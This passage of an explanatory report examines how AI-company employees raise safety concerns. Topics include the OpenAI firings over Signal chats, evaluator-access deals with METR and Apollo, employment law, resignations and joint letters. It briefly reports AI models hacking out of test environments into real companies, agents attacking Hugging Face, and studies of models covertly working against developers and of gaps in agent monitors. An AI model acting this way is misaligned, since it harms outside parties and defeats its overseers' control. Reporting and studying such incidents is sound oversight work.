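OpenAI replied publicly on 9 October. According to CBS News, the company said that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that it tolerates good-faith mistakes. OpenAI agreed that keeping models monitorable requires an industry-wide commitment, and said many of its researchers already worked productively with outside safety groups. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* adds that the company later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct", again without details.

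The public learned about the phones and the Signal chats only later in October, from the Journal's investigation. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the newspaper that the company had not approved Signal, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley.

| Claim | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Korbak worked with METR on OpenAI's behalf | Documented |
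| Some of the three used disappearing messages with Greenblatt | Documented; they dispute that this was misconduct |
| Wang opened a sensitive email addressed to an executive | Admitted by Wang, who says it was a mistake |
| OpenAI authorised Balesni to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt | Alleged by Balesni |
| The three gave company secrets to outsiders | Suspected by OpenAI; all three deny it |
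| Greenblatt passed secrets to The Information | Suspected by OpenAI, according to Balesni; Greenblatt denies it |
| The three committed further breaches | Alleged by OpenAI without details; disputed |
| OpenAI fired them for their safety advocacy | Alleged by the three; OpenAI denies it |

Neither side's account is entirely satisfactory. Korbak first wrote that he had received no details, but later said that OpenAI had objected to "unsanctioned channels". He and Balesni now say its leaders cited the disappearing messages, which is more explanation than his first post suggested. OpenAI's position on Wang is hard to follow, since its spokeswoman said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself.

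OpenAI had reason to worry about leaks. Besides the Astra story, the authorities had recently arrested a Saudi national for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Disappearing messages would make any leak investigator more suspicious. But the deleted messages may also have contained evidence that would clear the three researchers, and nothing public connects the researchers to the Astra story.

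Balesni raised a third possibility when he wrote that part of him wished it had been "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". This explanation fits the public facts at least as well as deliberate punishment does. OpenAI could clear up much of this by telling the three in writing what each had done, as Balesni has invited it to, and letting them decide whether to publish the answer.

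### How others responded

METR declined to comment on the dismissals when NPR asked. It said separately that it takes confidentiality seriously, and Redwood said the same. METR's silence is understandable, since it needed OpenAI's cooperation for future work, but it is also the organisation best placed to say whether Korbak's conduct was normal.

Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that embedded evaluators depend on trust between safety researchers, executives and the evaluators themselves, and that the dismissals would undermine that trust. Girish Sastry, another former employee, accused the company of giving vague explanations and waiting for people to forget. Mowshowitz found that current employees had not commented. They may have been afraid to, or known too little to take a side.

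Engadget reported that the dismissals also attracted lawmakers' attention. As of December 2026, there was no known court ruling or congressional finding on either account.

The three feared that OpenAI would withdraw from METR, but it has not done so. METR announced on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings.

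The effect on staff is much harder to observe. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. He isn't a neutral witness, but if he is right, METR would learn less from the people who understand OpenAI's logs, however many logs OpenAI gave it. Wang worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

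OpenAI had already fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks in April 2024 after an internal investigation, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Silicon could not establish what they were alleged to have leaked.

Aschenbrenner gave his account two months later on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets. After a serious security incident, he said, he shared the memo with some board members, and the company gave him a formal warning for doing so. He said OpenAI later told him the memo was a major reason he was fired rather than warned again. TheZvi notes that he had also been one of the few employees who refused to sign the November 2023 letter demanding Altman's return.

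The alleged leak was a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures that Aschenbrenner had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said that he had removed sensitive material first and that sharing such documents was normal at OpenAI. He also said that when he asked what had been confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI had publicly given its Superalignment team a four-year goal in 2023, so a reader could have guessed similar dates. In July 2024 the company told the New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

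Aschenbrenner admits that he shared a document, but he and OpenAI disagree about whether it was confidential and whether sharing it was the real reason for his dismissal. The three researchers in the later case deny sharing anything confidential, and outsiders don't know what OpenAI thinks they shared. Mowshowitz suggests that the first case may have influenced the second, because OpenAI looked worse once Aschenbrenner could repeat the specific reason it had given him.

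### What would make the boundary clear

Before the October dismissals, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) called for clearer standards than the evaluator's own pilot had achieved on what companies should disclose to assessors and to the public.

Written rules on what staff may share with evaluators would remove much of the guesswork, provided they also covered subjects nobody had thought of. They could do this by listing a few exceptions and allowing staff to share everything else. Investigations consist largely of unexpected questions, and an employee who may share only what is listed has to seek permission to answer each one.

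Companies could also name the people the list applies to. If OpenAI had told staff that Greenblatt was approved for the Hugging Face investigation only on Slack and only until the end of August, Korbak would have known not to use Signal, and OpenAI could have pointed to a simple rule if he did.

Evaluators need a contractual right to talk to staff in private. Without one, managers can decide which staff evaluators meet and sit in on the conversations. Managers may still guess who said what, but privacy makes it harder for them to identify and blame the right person.

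The company should also promise not to punish anyone for answering an evaluator honestly within the rules. A promise made only to the evaluator may do little for staff, who might not be able to enforce it. English law lets an outsider enforce a contract that expressly gives them that right or purports to benefit them, and American courts generally ask whether the parties intended the benefit. Putting the promise in the company's agreement with its employees would be safer. The company could still dismiss someone who used an interview as cover for stealing secrets, but it would have to state what the person had done.

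### What the companies agreed to

In September 2026, Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Altman called it "a great idea" on 12 September and said OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September, several companies also promised in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, point out that OpenAI fired three researchers two days after the accord. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published between the accord and the dismissals, warned that the pledges might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

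Anthropic was the first to announce detailed terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it explained that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it gives evaluators the information and lets them publish evidence and conclusions. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company encourages staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

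Anthropic's agreement with METR excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing the content. The exclusions give Anthropic employees a fairly clear rule, but they could also keep an employee from fully explaining a concern. If Anthropic developed a model whose reasoning was harder to read, for example, she could tell METR that monitoring had become worse but might have to leave out why, because architecture is excluded.

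Anthropic's other evaluators have narrower rights. SecureBio, which reviews biological and chemical risks, needs the company's approval to publish. Staff who confide in an evaluator should therefore find out whether it needs such approval.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Depending on the assessment, the assessors may get access to source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk with the researchers responsible for the work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

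Apollo's terms bear most directly on staff views. It will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could covertly work against their developer and whether the safeguards would detect this. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

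This rule helps prevent errors, because an engineer can misremember, but it works much better for facts than for opinions. If she tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two days, Apollo can look for the logs. If she says that most of her team thought the safety tests were rushed, there may be no logs. Apollo would then have to ask OpenAI to confirm a criticism of itself, and OpenAI would learn from the request that someone had criticised it.

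| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Written limits on what staff may share | Yes, with listed exceptions | Access depends on the assessment; no list for staff reported |
| Named contacts | A team of six from METR | A team of six from Apollo; details for the others vary |
| Access to staff | Staff encouraged to share; METR has proposed private interviews | Discussions with responsible staff; limits on what Apollo may publish from them |
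| Protection for staff who answer | None reported | None reported |

METR proposed on 14 October that developers allow private staff interviews. Its agreement with Anthropic was announced the next day, but it is unclear from reports whether Anthropic accepted that proposal. The most important gap is in the last row of the table. Both companies have general policies against retaliation, but such policies also applied to OpenAI's staff in October. If a company made an explicit promise, it would at least have to explain why the promise didn't cover an employee's answer to an evaluator.

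### Organisations that advise insiders

Staff who are unsure whether they may speak can ask for advice first. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders put questions anonymously to independent experts without revealing confidential information. For example, an engineer could ask how worrying it is when a monitor's detection rate falls by a third, without saying whose monitor it is.

Psst, a non-profit that Scorah co-founded, offers an encrypted "digital safe". An insider can leave information there and ask Psst to hold it until someone else raises a similar concern, so that neither has to come forward alone. Whistleblower Aid, an American non-profit, provides lawyers. Its best-known client is Frances Haugen, who gave Facebook's internal documents to the SEC and the Wall Street Journal in 2021.

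All three organisations depend on donations and grants. Politico reported in 2021 that Luminate, a foundation set up by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, had given Whistleblower Aid $150,000 the year before. A company can use such funding to suggest that a whistleblower is acting for a donor, though the funding doesn't affect whether her documents are genuine. Some advisers are also campaigners. Koch and Scorah, in their article with Turner, accused OpenAI of policing its safety staff instead of its own behaviour. Such advisers can still give an insider good advice, but they may not be neutral about her employer.

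None of these organisations can prevent a dismissal or make an unlawful disclosure lawful. Conversations with a lawyer are normally privileged, but conversations with a technical expert usually aren't, so a court might order the expert to reveal them. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets also covers confidential disclosures to a lawyer about a suspected breach of law, but not disclosures to an engineer at a non-profit. For both reasons, an insider should generally talk to a lawyer before approaching a technical expert.

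She should also avoid making contact from a phone that her employer might ask to see. California generally forbids employers from asking for an employee's personal messages, but makes an exception when they reasonably believe the messages are relevant to a misconduct investigation. OpenAI's security team was investigating a suspected leak when it asked the three to unlock their phones.

This kind of advice helps people who know they are about to take a risk. Balesni, Korbak and Wang say they believed their outside contacts fell within the scope of their jobs, so they would have had little reason to ask a whistleblower organisation whether those contacts were safe.

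## Speaking publicly by name in a personal capacity

Staff who don't want to go through an evaluator can publish their views themselves. In September 2026, Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote on social media that "AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction". According to Nolan, Marks began by saying he was posting in a personal capacity and not on behalf of Anthropic.

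### What the disclaimer does

A disclaimer like this lets readers know whose view they are getting. Without one, they might mistake a team leader's post for a company announcement, and the company might have to deny that it had changed its position.

The disclaimer does not release an employee from a confidentiality agreement or a non-disparagement clause. If Marks had included an unpublished test result, he would have broken his contract whatever he wrote at the top of the thread. The disclaimer also does not prevent dismissal, since an employer may object to a post even when nobody mistakes it for company policy.

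Company lawyers have some reason to worry even about a post that every reader understands to be personal, because it can still be used as evidence against the company. In US federal courts, an opponent can use an employee's statement this way if the employee made it while working there and it concerned a matter within the job, even if the company didn't authorise it. California's state courts are stricter and generally require that the speaker had authority to speak for the company on the subject.

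Disclaimers also suit opinions better than factual claims. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This is an observation about his colleagues, and readers believe it because he works with them, so it isn't a purely personal statement even though he said he was speaking only for himself.

People who repeat the claim may drop the disclaimer. Senator Bernie Sanders, responding to that week's warnings from Anthropic staff, said that "the very people building this technology" admitted it could threaten humanity's future. A politician making that point has little reason to add that some of them were speaking personally.

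### What American law lets an employer do

The First Amendment restrains only the government, so a private company can dismiss someone for a post that the government couldn't punish. Most American jobs are also "at will", which means the employer can dismiss someone for any reason that isn't unlawful, or for no reason.

The National Labor Relations Act, which protects group action over working conditions, can also cover an employee who speaks alone if she is trying to start such action. Jacob Coxon ended his resignation thread by asking other researchers whether they should "call for different conditions". If he had still worked at Anthropic, he could have argued that he was trying to organise his colleagues. But he seems to have meant the conditions under which companies build superintelligence, which are less clearly working conditions than pay and hours are.

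Marks would probably not get that far, because he leads a team. The Act excludes supervisors, including anyone who uses independent judgement to assign or direct other employees' work and is accountable for it.

California gives employees more protection. Sections 1101 and 1102 of its Labor Code forbid employers to control employees' political activities or to influence them by threatening dismissal. The state's Supreme Court held in 1979 that these sections protect support for a cause as well as for a party or candidate. In *Ali v. L.A. Focus Publication* (2003), an appeal court let a man pursue a claim that the newspaper he worked for had dismissed him for criticising a congresswoman on the radio.

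A Californian researcher who calls for a law to slow AI development has a good argument that this is political activity. Her protection is less clear if she only says that the technology has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, because that is a forecast. So endorsing a bill may be legally safer for her than explaining why she thinks it is needed. She would also have to show that the company dismissed her for her politics and not, for example, for revealing confidential information.

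New York's equivalent law is much narrower. It protects running for office, campaigning for candidates and political fundraising outside work, so it does not cover a post about extinction. British employees have more general protection, because after a qualifying period their employer needs a fair reason to dismiss them.

### Coxon, Hubinger and Marks

Researcher Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, for three years, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote in a thread that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces most of the thread.

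He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. Anthropic's staff had, he said, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that a private company should not be launching from its Slack. His complaint was that neither company's safety work could withstand the pressure to compete. He didn't call the work fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

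Coxon wrote, without giving a probability, that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, adds that he thought events could be out of control by the end of 2027. He was still optimistic about coordination. He thought the attack on Hugging Face had made it more feasible for American companies to agree on a slower pace, but that preventing a global race might take a step as drastic as a temporary ban on improving models.

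Jacob Coxon denied that his frightening claims about AI were a marketing stunt, an obvious suspicion because such claims also advertise the product's power. According to Pearl (2026), in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, he told Axios that he had left Anthropic before his equity vested, so he had no shares that would profit from a stunt. This removes one reason to doubt his sincerity, though it doesn't make his forecast more accurate.

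Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied to Coxon's post while still working for the company. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, and "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this at more than 10 per cent within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence (ensuring that such a system reliably does what people intend) and was "not clearly on track" to get one. He later clarified that he considered the risk from present models low and was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

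Hubinger moves between "I" and "we" in these posts, which makes it harder to say whose view they contain. The probability is plainly his own, but he is talking about Anthropic when he writes that "we" have no plan and when he refers to what "we say in our latest Risk Report". The passages quoted in the press have no disclaimer, and adding one would not have done much to make the sentence about the plan a personal view. Stanciuc exaggerates Hubinger's position a little by calling him a serving executive who spoke unprompted. Hubinger leads a team, and he was answering a colleague.

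Marks gave no number, but he wrote that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He also pointed to models from more than one developer that had recently hacked their way out of secure test environments and into real companies. Readers could check this because the companies had already published accounts of the incidents.

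Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic did not immediately respond to the AP or the Wall Street Journal, and it does not appear to have issued a statement about Coxon since. There is also no public sign that it disciplined Hubinger or Marks. Four days after the resignation, Amodei called in an essay for the industry to slow down. He had already signed a joint statement about slowing AI development in July, so he may well have been planning the essay already rather than replying to Coxon.

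### The Palisade interviews

The posts encouraged others to seek the views of more insiders. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the capabilities and motivations of AI systems, published video interviews with twelve current or former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic on the website frominside.ai. Palisade says it broadly agrees with Coxon, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

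At least two of the twelve still worked at Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10 per cent or more, which he called "ridiculously high", as The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports. He said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Mary Phuong responded to the suspicion that such warnings are marketing by telling viewers they should distrust her because the company pays her. These remarks don't criticise Google in particular, which makes them a useful example for staff whose contracts may forbid such criticism.

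Former employees went further. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Daniel Kokotajlo said that probably nobody would control a superintelligence. Jeffrey Ladish, the only participant from Anthropic, said he had left because AI development needs real government oversight. With so few people, the difference between current and former staff may be due to chance. It may also be that people with the most extreme estimates are more likely to leave, or that leaving makes people more willing to say what they think.

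Irving disagreed with one of the main points in the September posts, where Coxon and Marks both described companies that feel unable to stop because a less responsible rival would overtake them. Irving told Reuters that companies exaggerate how far this is a coordination problem and could simply stop on their own. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* criticizes the interviews for offering no agreed remedy. This is fair, but twelve people speaking for themselves have no obligation to agree on one.

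Palisade says in its FAQ that the participants are not a representative sample. It approached people through its contacts, those with something to say were more likely to accept, and members of safety teams are over-represented. So far, it had also published only 12 of the 22 interviews it had recorded.

### Joshua Achiam's criticism of OpenAI

General warnings about AI are easier for an employer to tolerate than criticism of something it has just done. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, tested this in October 2025. OpenAI was defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk, and its lawyers had sent subpoenas to several non-profits that had criticised the company. One was Encode, which had campaigned for SB 53. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinnertime with a demand for his private messages.

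Achiam responded on X, writing that he was speaking "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career" and that the subpoenas didn't "seem great". He added that OpenAI could not do things that made it "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas. He said that Encode had supported Musk's side in the case and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics.

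Achiam revealed nothing confidential, because Calvin had already described the subpoena in public. But Achiam was a fairly senior employee who publicly disapproved of a particular legal tactic while his employer was still using it. He also thought he might suffer for speaking out, and a person in his position would know the company's habits better than outsiders.

Achiam kept his job after the post. In February 2026, OpenAI dissolved his seven-person team and he became chief futurist, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. Achiam said that the team's research was wrapping up. Two months later, he appeared alongside Altman at an OpenAI event about superintelligence, which suggests that he was still in good standing. Nothing public connects the end of his team to his criticism of the subpoenas, but a suspicious colleague might still conclude, rightly or wrongly, that he lost the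 team for speaking out.

### Leaving in order to speak

Some people conclude that they can't say what they want while they are employed. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 at the age of 75. He wrote that he left so he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, and that the company had acted very responsibly. He later said that Google had encouraged him to stay and work on safety, but that people at a big company censor themselves. A disclaimer or legal protection would not have solved that problem, because he held back out of a feeling that it was wrong to damage his employer.

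Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on preparing for advanced AI, wrote when he left in October 2024 that the company had become so prominent, and reviewed publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about. He accepted that some review was reasonable.

Public departures over safety or ethics have mostly come from OpenAI. El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* lists twelve, including Coxon's. Ten people left OpenAI, starting with one who co-founded Anthropic in 2021, and two left Anthropic. The list omits at least one well-known case, so the true number is higher.

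Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced her resignation in a New York Times essay in February 2026, objecting to advertising in ChatGPT. She argued that users had confided in the chatbot on an unprecedented scale, and that advertising revenue would give OpenAI strong incentives to break its own rules, despite its promise that adverts would not influence ChatGPT's answers. Readers could follow her whole argument because the advertising plan was public.

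Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned the same week with a two-page letter. He warned that "the world is in peril" and wrote that he had constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He gave no concrete examples and said he planned to study poetry. Tech Brew doubted that employees who "gesture vaguely" at existential concerns and then disappear would slow anything down. The criticism is a bit harsh, because Sharma's confidentiality obligations may have kept him from giving the examples that would have made his letter persuasive.

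Resigning protects people from dismissal, but much of what restrained them stays in place, and they lose some advantages.

| What affects the speaker | Current employee | Former employee |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of dismissal | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality agreement | Applies | Still applies |
| Non-disparagement clause | Applies if the contract has one | May still apply, or begin with an exit agreement |
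| Unvested equity | Continues to vest | Usually lost |
| Knowledge of unreleased models | Current | Soon out of date |
| Influence on decisions | From inside | Only from outside |

Resigning attracts attention, but an employee can do it only once. Sharma and Hitzig both left about five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They can comment on the attack, but they know no more than other outsiders about how their former employers handled that summer's incidents. Hubinger can still read internal reports and object in a meeting before his employer makes a decision.

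Nanda's reason for staying and Ladish's reason for leaving are both sensible, and which is better depends largely on the job. An engineer who makes models more capable can't easily claim that staying reduces the danger. Coxon, for example, worked on pretraining, so if he was right about the race, his work was speeding it up. A safety researcher can make the claim more easily, although wanting to keep the salary is also a motive for making it.

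### When the speaker runs the research

A disclaimer can achieve less the more senior the speaker is. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a post arguing that more powerful AI would be needed to make later systems safe. But he also called the race towards recursive self-improvement risky, and favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for all companies. According to Nolan, OpenAI told reporters two days later that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

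If a junior engineer had written the post, readers could have treated it as disagreement with the training run. But Pachocki helps decide what OpenAI trains. When he says the industry should slow down, people reasonably ask whether OpenAI will, and he can't avoid the question by saying he is speaking for himself. The July statement on slowing AI development raises a similar question, since its signatories included Pachocki, Amodei and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*.

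Senior leaders can still have personal opinions. A chief scientist's estimate of the chance of catastrophe is no more binding on the company than a junior researcher's, and the board may disagree with him about it. A disclaimer that he speaks only for himself fails when he recommends something he has the power to do, or at least to push for. Even then, he may have argued internally for a slower pace and lost. Outsiders would need to know whether he did before calling him a hypocrite, and he probably isn't free to tell them.

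### Whether tolerated dissent is good for business

Anthropic benefits from its reputation for letting staff voice their worries publicly. Coxon moved there from OpenAI earlier in 2026 because the company was known for its safety work, and once there he found its efforts sincere. If a reputation for candour attracts researchers whom every company wants to hire, Anthropic gives up little by tolerating a few alarming posts to keep that reputation.

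The posts by current staff were also less hostile than the headlines implied. Hubinger agreed about the danger but said that Anthropic was doing its best. Marks explained that companies continue partly because they fear worse competitors, which is close to Anthropic's own reason for existing. Coxon, who had left by then, knew that argument and rejected it. A cynic could say that Anthropic tolerates staff who call the technology terrifying, provided they don't say that Anthropic should stop building it.

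It seems more likely that Hubinger meant what he said, and that Anthropic gained something by leaving him alone, than that the warnings were all public relations. Sanders responded to them by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, which would be an odd thing for a company to seek a few weeks before selling shares. Hubinger's admission that there was no plan is also hard to use as advertising.

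Achiam's post is better evidence of tolerance, because he criticised a decision that OpenAI was defending. Outsiders would learn most from even rarer cases, such as one in which a current employee publicly says that a particular model should not be released and still has the same job and access a year later.

### Speaking before a share offering

Anthropic filed confidentially for its planned public offering in June 2026. American securities law restricts what a company may say at this stage, because regulators don't want it to excite investors before they can read a prospectus. The company generally may not offer the shares until it files its registration statement publicly, and the Securities and Exchange Commission interprets "offer" to include publicity that stirs up interest. In 2004, Playboy published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's offering, and Google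 dealt with the problem by reproducing the interview in its prospectus.

These rules are aimed at the company and people acting for it. A researcher who warns that her employer's product might kill everyone is unlikely to be trying to sell its shares, although some people regard such warnings as marketing. During an offering, she would run more legal risk by boasting about an unreleased model. But a company's lawyers may prefer to tell all staff to say nothing, since a single rule is easier to enforce than a distinction between good and bad publicity. No such instruction from Anthropic or OpenAI is public, and Hubinger and Marks both posted while Anthropic's confidential filing was pending.

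The prospectus creates a second problem because it must disclose the material risks of the business, and investors who lose money can sue if it is misleading. If it describes the company's safety work more optimistically than its alignment lead does on X, his posts could support their case. TheZvi's *AI #192* noted, after Anthropic made its filing public in October, that the company's message to investors differed from its other rhetoric. Lawyers who notice such a gap can make the prospectus franker, but asking staff to be more careful is less work.

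An offering also gives an employee more to report to the Commission, because the prospectus may contain false statements about AI risk. Once the shares are listed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act would also protect her if she reasonably believed that the company was defrauding shareholders and told her manager, a federal agency or a member of Congress. Posting the same complaint on X would not give her that protection.

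## Joint letters and staff groups across companies

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, he, Hubinger and Marks had all signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a joint statement by more than a thousand employees of AI companies. Signing a statement like this is usually much safer than posting alone, and it lets staff see how many of their colleagues agree, which they can't learn from a single post.

### Why it is easier to sign together

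Each person who signs a letter is less likely to be dismissed for it when more colleagues sign, because a company can dismiss only so many people. If a company is willing to lose five employees and every signer is equally at risk, each has a one in two chance of dismissal when ten people sign and a one in 200 chance when a thousand do. In practice, organisers and staff who are easy to replace are more at risk than a chief scientist. Large companies can also dismiss more people than staff might expect. In April 2024, Google fired 28 employees after sit-ins over Project Nimbus, and more soon afterwards, although occupying an office gives an employer a better excuse than signing a letter does.

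Signers also don't have to write their own statements. An employee who writes a post in a hurry may exaggerate or reveal something confidential. Several people have usually read a joint letter before she sees it, and they can catch such mistakes.

Staff who worry privately may not know that their colleagues do too. After Coxon resigned, one Anthropic employee wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public", The Irish Times reports. People in that chat already knew each other's views, but staff elsewhere did not. When a list of names is published, everyone can see who shares the concern, and each reader knows that the others have seen it too. Game theorists call this common knowledge. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, cited common knowledge as his reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, commented that people at the various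 labs, in China as well as the United States, can coordinate once they see that the others also want to slow down.

### Granovetter's threshold model

In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of how people decide whether to join a collective act. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before she will. His main example was a riot, but the model applies just as well to signing a joint letter.

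Suppose ten colleagues are considering a letter and can all see how many people have signed it. Each has a threshold, the number of signatures they need to see before they sign, and the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The person with a threshold of 0 signs first, and then the person with a threshold of 1 signs. Those two signatures are enough for the next person, and so on until all ten have signed.

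Now suppose the second person is slightly more cautious and has a threshold of 2. The first person signs, but nobody is willing to be second, so the letter gets only one signature.

Suppose the organisers then allow anonymous signatures, which are less risky, and this lowers everyone's threshold by one, except the first person's, which is already zero. Two people now have a threshold of 1, so both sign after the first person does. That makes three signatures, which is enough for the people with thresholds of 2 and 3 to join, and the rest follow.

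| Group | Thresholds | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| Second person more cautious | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| Same cautious group, with anonymous signing | 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 10 |

The first two groups have almost identical opinions, but a manager who saw only the results would think that dissent was widespread in the first and limited to one person in the second. A letter that attracts few signatures is therefore weak evidence that staff are content.

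The example assumes that people take an anonymous signature as seriously as a named one. If they counted it as half a signature, and nobody who signed anonymously later added a name, the third letter would stop at four. So organisers who want anonymous signatures to persuade anyone need to show that the signatures are real.

Organisers can also avoid relying on someone to sign second. They can let people sign on the condition that a certain number of others do, and publish the letter only if enough agree. Everyone in the cautious group would sign alongside nine others, so this method would get ten signatures where open signing got one. Organisers can also collect signatures quietly before publishing. *Pacing the Frontier* had more than a thousand signatures on the day it appeared, so its organisers had presumably gathered many of them in advance.

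### How organisers verify signatures

A verified anonymous signature is one whose employer the organisers have confirmed but whose name they withhold. The details differ between letters, but organisers typically go through these steps:

1. The signer fills in a form with her name, employer and job title, and chooses whether to make her name public.
2. The organisers send a single-use link to her company email address, which only someone with access to that account can open. If she doesn't want the message in her work inbox, they may accept other evidence, such as a photograph of her staff badge or a colleague who can vouch for her.
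3. Someone checks for duplicates, invented names and people who have left the company. This can take days for a popular letter, so the public count may lag behind.
4. The organisers publish her name, or the word "Anonymous" next to her employer.
5. They delete the anonymous signer's details, or store them securely if they expect to have to defend the count.

A joint letter can list a signatory under a different name from the one the organisers checked. An OpenAI employee known on X as roon appears under that name on *Pacing the Frontier*. He said he had signed with his real name and the organisers thought "roon" was cooler.

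The verification email is a weak point because the employer controls the mailbox and can search it. A badge photograph avoids this but would identify the signer if somebody stole it from the organisers. A company could also subpoena the organisers' records, as OpenAI did with Encode's private messages. Organisers can't hand over records they have already deleted, but they may have a legal duty to keep records once they expect a lawsuit.

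The public list can also reveal who anonymous signers are. On 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier* had one anonymous signer from Imbue and one from humans&, both small companies where a manager might guess who signed. One anonymous Anthropic employee left a comment about speaking with politicians, which most engineers at the company probably don't do. Anyone who saves copies of the list at intervals can see roughly when an anonymous signature appeared, and an employer could compare that time with its email records.

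Signers face the greatest danger when someone publishes their names. Before Venezuela's 2004 recall vote on President Hugo Chávez, a member of the National Assembly posted the names and national ID numbers of the petition's signers online. Ethereum IPTF, a privacy project connected with the Ethereum blockchain, reports that public employees on the list lost their jobs. In 2018, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held Venezuela responsible for dismissals based on the list.

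The project proposes a petition that keeps no list of signers, so a hacker or a court would have no such record to obtain. Signers would prove cryptographically that they are eligible and have signed only once, and the public would see only totals. This wouldn't help the lone signer at Imbue much, since a total of one from a small company is still revealing. Readers would also lose the named signatures that make many letters persuasive.

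### "We Will Not Be Divided"

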